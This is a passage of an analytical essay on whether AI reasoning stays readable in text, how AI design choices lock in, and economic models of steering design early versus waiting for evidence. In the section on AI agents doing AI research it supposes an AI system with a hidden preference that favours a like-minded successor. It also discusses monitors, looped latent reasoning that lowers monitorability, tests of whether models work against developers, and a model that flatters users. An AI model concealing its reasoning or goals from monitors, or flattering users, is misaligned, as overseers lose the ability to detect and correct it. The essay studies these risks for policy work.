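In July 2025, someone trying to steer AI design early could have known why long reasoning had to pass through text and what might change that. All four dangers on the list were real possibilities, and researchers could describe them before any leading developer had released a model with this problem. One purpose of latent reasoning, saving computing power, was also clear, so anyone who asked Liebert and Schmidt's question could have predicted that companies would want it.

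The steerer could not have known how much each danger would matter. Many critics focused on the architecture, but better text prediction and ordinary reinforcement learning also mattered. No one knew how much safety a company would lose by adopting a modest amount of looping, and studies of small models still have not settled this. These quantities determine how much performance is worth giving up for readable reasoning. Most of the evidence about them came from studying advanced models after developers had built them, as people who prefer to wait would expect.

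But waiting meant that OpenAI lost the chance to use the results of its broad study of the causes when it designed Astra. The model had already been on sale for two months when the company published the study. How soon such a design choice becomes hard to reverse is a separate question.

The original requests still look sensible. Outsiders learned of the decline through published tests of monitorability. The warning against firm commitments also looks right as far as it concerned a particular format. A promise to keep the ordinary transformer and leave its reasoning alone would not have addressed some causes of the decline and would have blocked a possible remedy. The request to weigh monitorability against other goals has been less effective. OpenAI says it did so and limited its use of looping, but monitorability still fell.

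Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the 2025 paper's first authors, have since taken a firmer position. Both had joined OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The three believe their work on monitorability was the reason. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a joint letter reported by Understanding AI, the three say that AI companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety.

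That is stronger than asking developers to consider the matter, but it would still let a company stop relying on readable reasoning once it had something as good. It also protects monitors' ability to catch misbehaviour rather than a particular format. A company could use looping if it showed that monitors still caught as much misbehaviour, whether they read the model's text, its actions or its internal states. If they caught less, the company could not excuse the decline by pointing out that the architecture was unchanged.

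Such a commitment could be expensive to keep. According to Inc. Russia's summary, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power to get the same result. A company that chose it would have higher costs than its rivals unless they did the same. This is why Kokotajlo and the dismissed researchers wanted a standard for the whole industry.

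Outsiders would also need to check the measurements. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Among other things, the team will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to work against its developers. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

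Even with a reliable measurement, developers would not know when to stop. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how much monitorability was enough to ensure safety in a given use, and no industry standard yet sets a level.

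## How quickly AI design choices harden

Discovering a design's faults late matters much less if developers can still change the design easily. People who want to steer early think AI designs harden quickly, while people who want to wait think developers will be able to change course for a long time. Economists have a similar disagreement about older technologies.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

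The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of this process in 1989. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, whether or not it is the better side.

Suppose two designs, A and B, compete for buyers. Half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each purchase of a design adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers, because engineers improve it as people use it. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and take whichever design is then worth more to them. At first they all pick their original favourite, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each buyer.

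If *n*ᴬ people have already chosen A and *n*ᴮ have chosen B, a buyer who naturally prefers B will take A when

8 + 0.1*n*ᴬ > 10 + 0.1*n*ᴮ,

which means when A leads by more than 20 adoptions. From then on every buyer chooses A, and B never recovers. In this example one design or the other reaches a lead of 21 after 441 adoptions on average (21²), and each is equally likely to win.

A small early push has a large effect. If a sponsor gives A a head start of 10 adoptions, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74%. At the beginning, a subsidy of just over 2 is enough to make any buyer switch. Once A leads by 100, it takes a subsidy of more than 8 to win over a buyer who prefers B, and more than 12 to win over one who prefers A. This increase illustrates the power problem. Arthur adds that a government can't easily keep two such designs in balance, because a subsidy to the losing design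 does nothing if it is small and drives out the leader if it is large.

In Arthur's model, buyers can't wait, keep their choice for good and don't think about what later buyers will do. Nobody owns either design, so nobody can cut its price to attract early customers. Each adoption also adds as much value to a design as the last. Arthur notes that if these gains run out, the two designs can share the market. But he thinks lock-in becomes more likely if buyers do look ahead, because a design that people expect to win gains customers for that reason alone.

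Unlike these buyers, AI developers choose again every time they train a new model. A company that regrets its training method can drop it in the next model if its chips and software allow. The model of buyers' choices therefore fits the long-lived parts of an AI system better than the parts developers rebuild every few months.

### How often an inferior design gets locked in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early choices can last, but doubt that markets often get stuck with a choice that people know to be worse and could profitably change. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they separate three claims that other writers tend to run together:

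- An early choice has lasting effects, but no better choice was available.
- An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
- An early choice is worse than an alternative that people knew about and could feasibly have adopted.

Liebowitz and Margolis regard the first two kinds of path dependence as common and say that convincing examples of the third are missing. In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from one technology and 4 from another, but the second becomes better once more than thirty people use it. Arthur expected buyers to get stuck with the first. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who knows the second is better can make money by buying the rights to it and paying early customers to adopt it. The owner of the better technology can afford to pay them more than a rival can, because that technology will eventually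 create more value.

Liebowitz and Margolis use video recorders as evidence. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years, until RCA began selling VHS machines there in the summer of 1977. A VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, so it could record for longer at the same picture quality. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Many people believed that Betamax was better and lost by bad luck, but if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about the quality of the two formats, buyers abandoned the early leader because VHS suited them better.

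This is a good reply to anyone who assumes the first AI design to succeed must stay dominant. It is less reassuring about safety, for two reasons. First, the Collingridge dilemma mostly concerns their second kind of case, in which people make a reasonable choice and discover the harm later. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count this as a market failure, since nobody could have done better with the knowledge available, but the harm is just as real and just as hard to undo.

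The other reason is that their remedy relies on an owner who can profit from the better design. The owner of VHS could charge for longer recordings because the customer got the benefit. Much of the benefit of a more alignable AI system would go to people who never buy it, such as those an accident would otherwise have harmed. The owner can't charge these people, so it can't use their gains to subsidise early adopters. Liability law could partly correct this, but only for harms that leave the company able to pay.

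### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is the most relevant historical case because a powerful sponsor steered its early development for reasons that had little to do with its eventual use. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel, came to dominate nuclear power although engineers considered other types better.

The US Navy wanted a reactor for submarines, and a light-water reactor could be compact, which matters much more in a submarine than in a power station. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but had trouble with leaks and replaced it with a water-cooled one. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, used a design from the naval programme. By the time other types were ready for sale, manufacturers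 and electricity companies had years of experience with light water. Most of the world's power reactors still use it.

Cowan attributes the outcome largely to this early adoption and heavy development. In Arthur's terms, the Navy adopted technology A many times before the ordinary customers arrived. It had good reasons to choose the design for submarines, and it could affect civilian power without intending to.

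It is harder to establish whether light water was the worse choice. Nobody built the main alternatives in comparable numbers, so nobody knows what they would have cost after the same amount of practice. Canada developed heavy-water reactors and kept building them, which suggests that an alternative can survive with a committed sponsor. The case also contradicts Liebowitz and Margolis less directly than it might seem to, because they later limited their conclusion to private markets and said that less is known about other settings (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998). Those settings include a navy buying submarines and a government laboratory or defence ministry buying AI.

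The Navy's influence is also evidence against the idea that a technology develops on its merits if left alone. If safety advocates don't try to steer AI design, other people with money and particular needs still will.

### Chips and data centres

In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers had the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the calculations slowly, and the field spent decades favouring other approaches. Graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for games and sold to players, turned out to be very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, and they now run AI. Hooker describes how Google used 16,000 processor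 cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and how another team did the same task a year later with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

Today's AI chips favour designs that rely on multiplying large grids of numbers. A design that needs different hardware, such as a neuromorphic chip, has to compete with designs that run on chips companies have improved for more than a decade. Hooker estimated that a new chip usually costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and the most advanced chips cost far more today. Google designed, built and installed its first AI chip in 15 months, but that chip also multiplied grids of numbers. Factories take longer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024.

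Data centres can go up quickly. Elon Musk's xAI said it built the first phase of its Memphis site in 122 days in 2024, helped by an empty factory it could move into. A large site more often takes a year or more, and a new power supply can take several years. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Much of this goes on buildings and power equipment that would be useful for almost any kind of computing. The chips are less adaptable, but companies typically write them off over five or six years, so they get to choose hardware again fairly often.

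*Path Dependence*, an entry in EH.net's encyclopedia of economic history, discusses the conditions under which early choices tend to last. The economic historian Paul David named three: parts that must fit together, returns that rise with adoption, and investment that is hard to reverse. Railway gauges meet all three. For example, a railway gains more from a gauge when connecting lines use it too. AI chips nearly meet them, because software libraries are written for particular chips, engineers learn those libraries, and companies pay for the chips before earning anything from them.

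One force works against this hardening. Arthur points out that a popular technology can bid up the price of what it needs, which makes it less attractive to the next buyer. Shortages of Nvidia's graphics processors have given AI companies a reason to use chips from Google and Amazon as well. This has kept several suppliers in business, but their chips all do the same kind of calculation, so AI designs that need a different kind have benefited little.

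### Architecture

The transformer's history shows that a dominant architecture can lose its position quickly. Google moved its translation service to recurrent networks in late 2016. Its researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and within about three years most leading work on language used it. One reason was that the transformer suited existing chips better. A recurrent network has to process a training text one token after another, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens at once, which makes fuller use of a graphics processor.

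Developers have since changed a good deal inside the transformer. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons attention makes between tokens, so long texts require a lot of computation. *Hybrid* models reduce this computation by replacing most of the attention steps with steps that keep a running summary of fixed size, as recurrent networks do. In 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen model that does this in three-quarters of its layers, and IBM released Granite models that do it in nine-tenths.

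The Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid model in January 2025 that used a form of attention that needs less computation in seven of every eight layers. Its M2 model, released that October, returned to ordinary attention throughout. MiniMax explained that the alternative had done worse on complicated reasoning at large scale, and that the software for running it was less mature. So a company can reverse a change of architecture in under a year. But the second reason is a typical sign of entrenchment, since the software for ordinary attention is better partly because so many people have used it.

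*Diffusion* language models depart further from the usual method. They start with text that has most or all of its words missing or scrambled, then fill in or correct many words at once over several passes. Google demonstrated one in May 2025, and the start-up Inception Labs sells another. They can be very fast, but no leading developer appears to have made one its main model by late 2026. Most of them also use transformer blocks, so the word "transformer" covers models that produce text in different ways.

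If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, looped models have gone further commercially and reached a leading product. They run on the same chips as ordinary transformers, so they didn't need a new industry to support them.

These examples suggest that developers can still adopt any architecture that runs well on existing chips and can reuse most of the existing software, even one that makes a system harder to align. They would be far less likely to adopt an architecture that people could understand much better but that ran ten times slower on today's hardware, even if it would do well on other hardware.

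### Training method

Training methods have changed faster than anything below them. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first public reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described how it trained the model. By the end of February, Google, Anthropic and xAI had also released reasoning models. In about six months, an industry that had relied mainly on text prediction and human preferences adopted large-scale reinforcement learning based on results.

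DeepSeek could do this because the new stage came after the old ones. It started with a model it had already trained to predict text, and put the computing cost of turning that model into R1 at $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for the original model. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Still, they show that a company could then cheaply try a different final stage of training, including one in which reviewers score individual steps.

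That stage is becoming more expensive. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the model's original training. Companies also build large collections of tasks with automatic checks, which are useful mainly for training on results. A company that moved to process-based training would have to replace many of those checks with people or models that can judge steps. In Arthur's terms, each new collection makes staying with the current method a little more valuable.

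### Form of reasoning

Much less investment depends directly on whether a model reasons in text. Monitors that read the chain of thought depend on it, as do investigators who reconstruct what an agent did and outside evaluators who check whether a model recognised a test. Customers mostly don't depend on it. Since o1's release, OpenAI has shown users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, so a business that builds on such a model usually relies on its answers and its price.

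This makes readable reasoning easy to abandon. Safety staff, evaluators and regulators would lose the most if a company replaced it, but they don't buy the product.

Going back to written reasoning could be much harder. Suppose latent reasoning lets a company do the same work with half the computing power. The company will lower its prices, take on more customers, or both, until its chips are busy again. If it later discovers that the hidden reasoning is dangerous and switches back, the same chips can serve only half as many requests. Reversing what looked like a software change then means turning customers away or waiting for more data centres, the slowest layer to change.

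A partial change has a similar but smaller effect. If looping saved 20% of the computing power, a company that gave it up would need 25% more chips to provide the same service. That might be tolerable for one model, but each further saving would make it more expensive to go back.

### What fast replacement proves

People who want to wait for clear evidence can fairly point out that AI companies replace their methods within months, whereas the car industry took decades to stop using lead. If developers moved to reasoning models in half a year, they might move to a safer method just as fast once they had that evidence.

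As far as the engineering goes, AI developers could probably change at least their training methods quickly. But the changes that spread fast all made models more capable or cheaper to run, and companies that ignored them would have lost customers. It is difficult to find a case in which the leading developers all gave up a more capable or cheaper method because another was safer. Past changes show that companies can switch quickly when they all want to, but are little evidence of how quickly they would switch at a loss.

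Most of these changes were also additions. Reasoning models kept the transformer, the chips and text prediction, and added a further stage. Removing something that later work depends on is usually harder than adding to it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, but it did so by restoring an earlier version of the same model. A company that wanted to remove latent reasoning after three years of building on it might have no recent model to go back to.

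### AI that does AI research

AI agents already write much of the code at leading AI companies. If they take over more of the research as well, switching to a different design could become cheaper. Much of an established design's lead comes from accumulated human work, which agents could reproduce at lower cost. They could rewrite software for a different chip, rebuild years of small improvements around a neglected design, and run experiments that no company would now pay people to do.

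The same agents would speed up everything else, and Arthur's model allows a rough comparison of the two effects. Suppose cheap research makes it so easy to catch up that each adoption adds 0.02 to a design's value instead of 0.1. A design then needs a lead of more than 100 adoptions to shut out its rival, and reaching that lead takes about 10,200 adoptions on average, or 23 times as many as before. The period in which either design could win would last a little over twice as long as before if developers also made their choices ten times as fast, but less than half as long if they made them fifty times as fast.

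Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between layers. Faster research helps with software more than with power lines and chip factories. Agents may also work best with the dominant design, because they were trained on the code and papers that people wrote about it. In that case, they would improve it faster than they improve its rivals and strengthen its lead.

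People would also have to trust the agents' comparisons. An AI system with a hidden preference could favour a successor that shared it, and researchers who can't read its reasoning would have trouble noticing. The design in use when AI takes over most of the research will therefore have a large influence on later designs. This is a reason to care about the design of those systems in particular, even if switching becomes easy afterwards.

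Agents can run a thousand laboratory tests in a week, but people will still need months to see how a system behaves in hospitals and banks. If new designs replace old ones more quickly, each might be obsolete before anyone has that evidence.

### Which layers are still open

Genus and Stirling suggest that people who know little about a new technology can still avoid the biggest mistakes with it by using what they know about similar decisions. Collingridge's four marks of inflexibility are that kind of knowledge. The ratings in this table are rough judgements about late 2026.

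| Layer | Lead time | Unit size | Capital cost | Special infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Two to five years for a new type of chip and the capacity to make it | Very large: single sites can cost billions of dollars | Very high, and mostly paid in advance | Chip factories, power supply, software for each chip |
| Architecture | Months for a variant, years for something unfamiliar | Large: a new leading model usually means a full training run | High at full scale, low for small tests | Chips and software that suit the transformer |
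| Training method | Weeks to months | Moderate: developers can often retrain an existing model | Moderate and rising | Collections of tasks, automatic checks, reviewers |
| Form of reasoning | Months, or longer if the architecture must change | Moderate | Low to leave written reasoning, possibly high to return | Monitors that read text; spare computing capacity |
| Tools and permissions | Days to weeks | Small: one product or customer at a time | Low | Connections to customers' software |

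For the next several years, any serious contender will effectively have to run on chips that multiply large grids of numbers. This lock-in matters less for safety than the spending on hardware might suggest. Those chips can run a wide range of designs, and the case that a neuromorphic system would be easier to align is much less developed than the case for readable reasoning. The main danger from the hardware is indirect, because full data centres make it expensive to return to any design that needs more computation.

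The choice of AI architecture is partly open. Developers will try variants that fit existing chips, and they can still reject those variants, as MiniMax did. A radically different architecture would need a sponsor on the scale of the US Navy.

The training method is also still open, but it gets a little harder to change each year as developers invest in tasks with automatic checks. Tools and permissions are the easiest layer to change, although standards for them also spread. Anthropic published a common format for connecting models to other software in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google had both adopted it by the following April. A widely adopted standard could outlast many generations of models even if it is insecure.

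The form of reasoning is the most urgent of these choices. Most long reasoning in AI models is still written as text, so companies can keep it readable just by forgoing some savings. Abandoning written reasoning is hard to reverse, and it becomes harder with each model that does more of its work outside the text. Written reasoning looks flexible by Collingridge's criteria only because it is easy to abandon.

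## What waiting is worth: a worked model

Companies can drop written reasoning in months but may not be able to afford to bring it back, so people who wait for better evidence about it may lose the choice. Whether they should wait anyway depends on how much the evidence would improve their decision and how likely they are to still have the choice when the evidence arrives. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, starting with decisions about wild land.

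### Quasi-option value

*Quasi-option value* is the value of keeping a choice open because information may arrive before the choice has to be made. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. They were thinking of land that cannot be restored once it is built on.

Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 50 but flood a valley. The valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or 80, with equal probability. Its average value is 40, so building the dam now has an expected net gain of 10. Now suppose people will know the valley's value in ten years, and going without the dam until then means losing 5. They would then build only if the valley is worth nothing, so waiting has an expected net gain of 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20. Waiting is better, even though the dam looked worthwhile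 on average. If nobody were going to learn anything, waiting would be worth only 10 − 5 = 5, so the quasi-option value is 15. This value doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk.

People often use this argument to support caution about new projects, but it applies to policies too. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent, for example when it requires equipment that has no other use. One reason to delay steering is that an industry that moves to a new AI design can't recover what it spent on retraining and special tools. But if the industry stays with the dominant design, the alternatives may fall too far behind to recover, which is a reason to steer soon. Someone therefore has to judge which mistake would be harder to undo before using irreversibility to argue for either choice.

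Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that the original result assumes information arrives with time, whatever people decide about the development. That assumption is often false for AI designs, because somebody has to build a rival design before anyone can study it. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) argues that for research facilities the effect is in principle the opposite of Arrow and Fisher's. The unknown benefits come from building the facility, so uncertainty about them can be a reason to go ahead.

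Even when information arrives by itself, the prospect of learning doesn't always justify more caution now. According to *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009), that prospect justifies more caution for every kind of information only if the decision-maker's preferences belong to a restricted class.

### Steering now or later

A small model shows what the decision depends on. All its numbers are invented, and the value of leaving the dominant design in place is set at zero.

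- A rival design is truly safer with probability *p* = 0.6.
- If it is safer, steering the industry to it gains *B* = 100. If it isn't, steering loses *L* = 60.
- Steering costs *c* = 5 now or *k* = 20 later, when the dominant design is more entrenched.
- Waiting reveals the truth about the rival with probability *q* = 0.8.
- After the wait, the choice is still open with probability *s*.

Steering now is worth

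*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* = 60 − 24 − 5 = 31.

Waiting is worth

*s*[*qp*(*B* − *k*) + (1 − *q*) max(0, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *k*)].

The first term in the brackets covers the cases where people learn that the rival is safer, so they steer and gain 80 after costs. If they learn that it isn't safer, they leave things alone and lose nothing. The second term covers the cases where they learn nothing and decide on the original odds. Steering is then worth 16 on average, so they steer. The brackets come to 38.4 + 3.2 = 41.6.

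If the chance *s* that the choice stays open is 0.5, waiting is worth 20.8, and people should steer now. If *s* is 0.9, waiting is worth 37.4, and they should wait. Waiting and steering now are worth the same when *s* is about 0.75. When *s* is 0.9, someone who ignored the evidence still to come would value waiting at only 14.4 and steer too early, because they would leave out the quasi-option value of 23.

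The answer therefore depends heavily on how quickly designs become hard to change, which varies across the layers of an AI system. Two people who agree about a design's safety can still disagree about when to act if one thinks *s* is 0.6 and the other thinks it is 0.9.

### Steering in a way that people can undo

So far, every mistaken steer has lost 60. Suppose instead that people discover a mistake with probability 0.8 and undo three-quarters of the mistakes they discover, which reduces the loss to 10. This might describe a standard that expires after two years while a few companies keep the old design working. The industry then undoes 60% of mistaken steers, so the average loss from a mistake is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30. Steering now is worth 60 − 12 − 5 = 43, more than steering irreversibly and more than waiting at either value of *s*.

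This comparison slightly understates the value of waiting, because it assumes nobody can undo a late steer. If people could undo one on the same terms, waiting would be worth 39.6 when *s* is 0.9, which is still less than 43.

The ranking changes with the strength of the early evidence:

| Chance the rival is safer (*p*) | Steer now, hard to undo | Steer now, easier to undo | Wait, *s* = 0.5 | Wait, *s* = 0.9 |
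|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1 | 17 | 12.8 | 23.0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 16.0 | 28.8 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 43 | 20.8 | 37.4 |
| 0.7 | 47 | 56 | 25.6 | 46.1 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 69 | 30.4 | 54.7 |

When the choice is likely to stay open, irreversible steering beats waiting only if *p* is above about 0.69. Steering that is easier to undo beats waiting if *p* is above about 0.48, or about 0.53 if people could also undo late steering. When the choice has an even chance of staying open, the thresholds fall to about 0.51 for irreversible steering and 0.36 for steering that is easier to undo.

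Being able to undo a steer is worth 18 when *p* is 0.4 but only 6 when *p* is 0.8. It is worth most when the evidence for the rival is weakest, which is usually early on.

Reversibility also costs money. When *p* is 0.6, making the steer easier to undo is worth up to 12 to people who are going to steer now. But if *s* is 0.9, waiting is the best option once the price goes above about 5.6. Between 5.6 and 12, paying for reversibility is better than steering without it but worse than waiting. Croy complained that nobody can tell early how much to spend on staying flexible. The model gives a maximum, but people can only calculate it if they are willing to estimate *p*, *q* and *s*.

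### Paying to learn

Waiting is worth less than steering now if little evidence arrives. If *q* is 0.2 instead of 0.8, waiting is worth 22.4, compared with 31 for steering now, even if the choice is certain to stay open. With *s* at 0.9, waiting is better only if *q* is above about 0.58. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, makes the same point about pausing AI development, arguing that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it.

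A third choice is to spend a limited amount on learning more before committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses this choice for companies that can adopt AI fully, wait, or run a small pilot to learn how AI would work in their own business without committing to more. A similar option exists when steering AI design. Suppose a fund keeps a rival AI design in working order, and this raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.9. Waiting is then worth 37.4 minus the cost of the fund, which beats irreversible steering now if the fund costs less than 6.4. If nobody has the power to steer now, the only alternative is waiting without a fund, and it is worth paying up to 16.6 for one.

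Spending in stages doesn't always create a useful option, though. According to earlier research cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the investor needs a credible right to go ahead, a limited loss if the project fails, and a real decision to make later. A fund for a rival design easily limits the loss. But the right to go ahead may not be credible if no leading company would adopt the design whatever the evidence showed, and there may be no real decision later if managers renew the funding every year out of habit.

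### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Economists have published more detailed models of the same problem. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch from a safe old technology to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. Industries using the new technology when disaster strikes may be unable to go back. In the model, people learn about the risk as time passes without a disaster, no matter how many industries have switched.

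In the model's main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at the start. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance that the technology is disastrous only to about 8%. Half of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. The best policy then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

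So a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly, at least when the possible damage is large, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a few years' delay is a relatively small loss and a permanent disaster is a larger one. Private companies would adopt the technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage.

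This result supports patience, but it doesn't transfer easily to choosing between AI designs. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people can keep using a safe technology while they wait. Someone who puts off steering AI keeps using the dominant design, which may be the dangerous one. The estimate of 40 to 60 years also depends on parameters chosen for illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions.

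### Two designs whose harms are unknown

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), addresses the steering question more directly. It models two rival technologies, either of which could be harmful. People can discover the harm only by using the technology. Scientists choose which one to improve, and companies choose which one to use. If half the economy uses each technology for a period and neither shows any harm, an initial 40% chance that one is harmful falls to 25%.

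Gans shows that moving research from A to B can be a mistake even when a regulator learns that A is harmful. Suppose each improvement adds 10 to a technology's value, and a harmful technology does damage of 14. After one improvement, A isn't worth using, but after a second it is worth 20 − 14 = 6 despite the harm. B has not yet had its first improvement, which would make it worth 10 minus the expected damage. If B has a 40% chance of being harmful, that is 10 − 5.6 = 4.4, so the regulator should put more research into A. More research should go to B if its chance of being harmful is below about 29%. At 20%, for example, B would be worth 7.2.

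This is a serious argument against assuming that diversity is always best. In AI, it would favour improving the dominant design until its benefits outweighed its risks, rather than switching to a rival people know little about. But the argument holds only if benefits can outweigh the damage and further improvements don't also increase the danger. However, Gans also finds that when one technology is ahead, too many scientists work on it, because they ignore how much their leaving sets back the other one. Public money for the neglected design can correct that.

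Gans then compares four ways of regulating a technology known to be harmful. Liability does at least as well as a tax on use, which does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research does worst, because companies keep using the harmful version that already exists. Liability has the advantage that users of the other technology, whose harm is still uncertain, also expect to pay if it turns out to be harmful, while the tax applies only where harm is already known.

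Some of Gans's assumptions make early restriction look worse than it may be for AI. In the model, companies and scientists can switch technologies freely between periods, which mostly leaves out the power problem. The regulator also concludes that a technology is safe if the whole economy uses it for one period without signs of harm, a test that leaded petrol could have passed in the 1930s. Gans also says that the case for bans gets stronger when the harm is greater than any benefit the technology can offer. Liability is also weakest in that case, because nobody can pay more than they have.

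In an extension, he considers what happens if researchers can find harms in the laboratory before anyone uses the technology. That gives more reason to be cautious about adoption and to put research first. The extension fits readable reasoning better than his main model does, because researchers can test how well monitors catch misbehaviour before a company releases an AI model.

### Speed limits and safety research

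Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology by waiting, while Gans assumes that they learn by using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how much the company may expand in each period that the regulator revises as information comes in. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does so because it values being able to hold back if bad news arrives, and its restraint also helps society.

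This work builds on *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), in which the best policy charges no extra tax on research up to a fixed quota. Neither paper is about choosing between designs. But a cap on how fast the industry commits to any one design would work like a higher *s* in the simple model, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide which design is best.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks what a delay achieves if nobody knows how productive safety research is. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay each new level of ability by no more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devotes all its computing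 power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17. The company has at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan compares full speed with a plan under which the company first does only safety research, then repeats the full-speed development path, reaching every level of ability late by the length of that first phase. By then its computing power has grown, so development needs a smaller share of it and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 8% under the plan, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two. These figures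 rest on judgements, not measurements, by the AI Futures Project, whose members are unusually worried about fast progress. Even if the figures are wrong, delay is worth only as much as the research people do during it, which is also why *q* matters so much in the simple model.

### Unlimited losses and several decision-makers

The simple model works with gains and losses of similar size, but its arithmetic is much less stable if one outcome is human extinction. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100,000. If steering changes its probability by one in a thousand, the result moves by 100, as much as the entire benefit *B*. The decision then depends on differences in probability too small for anyone to measure. Acemoglu and Lensman note that in Charles Jones's work on AI and existential risk, the answer depends crucially on how risk-averse people are and on whether there is a limit to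 how much more consumption can improve their lives. An analyst can cap the losses to get a usable answer, but that answer then depends largely on the cap chosen.

The model also assumes one decision-maker who receives all the gains and can move the whole industry. A company that bore the full cost of 5 but received only a tenth of the other gains and losses would value steering now at 0.1 × 36 − 5 = −1.4, and wouldn't do it. Attempts to steer can also fail. If each attempt works half the time, whether early or late, steering irreversibly now is worth 13, and so is waiting when *s* is 0.9. Waiting loses its advantage because the late attempt costs four times as much and is just as likely to fail.

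With several companies or countries, *s* isn't fixed either, because one company can close off the choice for everyone else by pressing ahead with the dominant design. Gan treats the rival only as a fixed deadline, and Gans leaves international coordination to future research. Both omissions matter for AI, because a country might reasonably wait if it were alone but lose too much by waiting if others did not.

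### Probabilities under ignorance

Collingridge would have rejected this kind of model. He thought Bayesian decision theory, which assigns probabilities to outcomes and picks the option with the best average outcome, tried to solve the information problem by calculation and was bound to fail. When people can't list all the outcomes, a figure such as *p* = 0.6 is a guess that can be mistaken for a measurement.

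A Bayesian can reply that *p* measures confidence, not a known frequency. People who refuse to state a number still have to decide, and if they decline to steer irreversibly when *s* is 0.9, they are acting as if *p* were below 0.69, given the other figures. Stating the number lets others challenge it and everyone revise it when evidence arrives. Experts who put *p* anywhere between 0.4 and 0.65 don't need to agree on an exact figure, because waiting beats irreversible steering throughout that range when *s* is 0.9.

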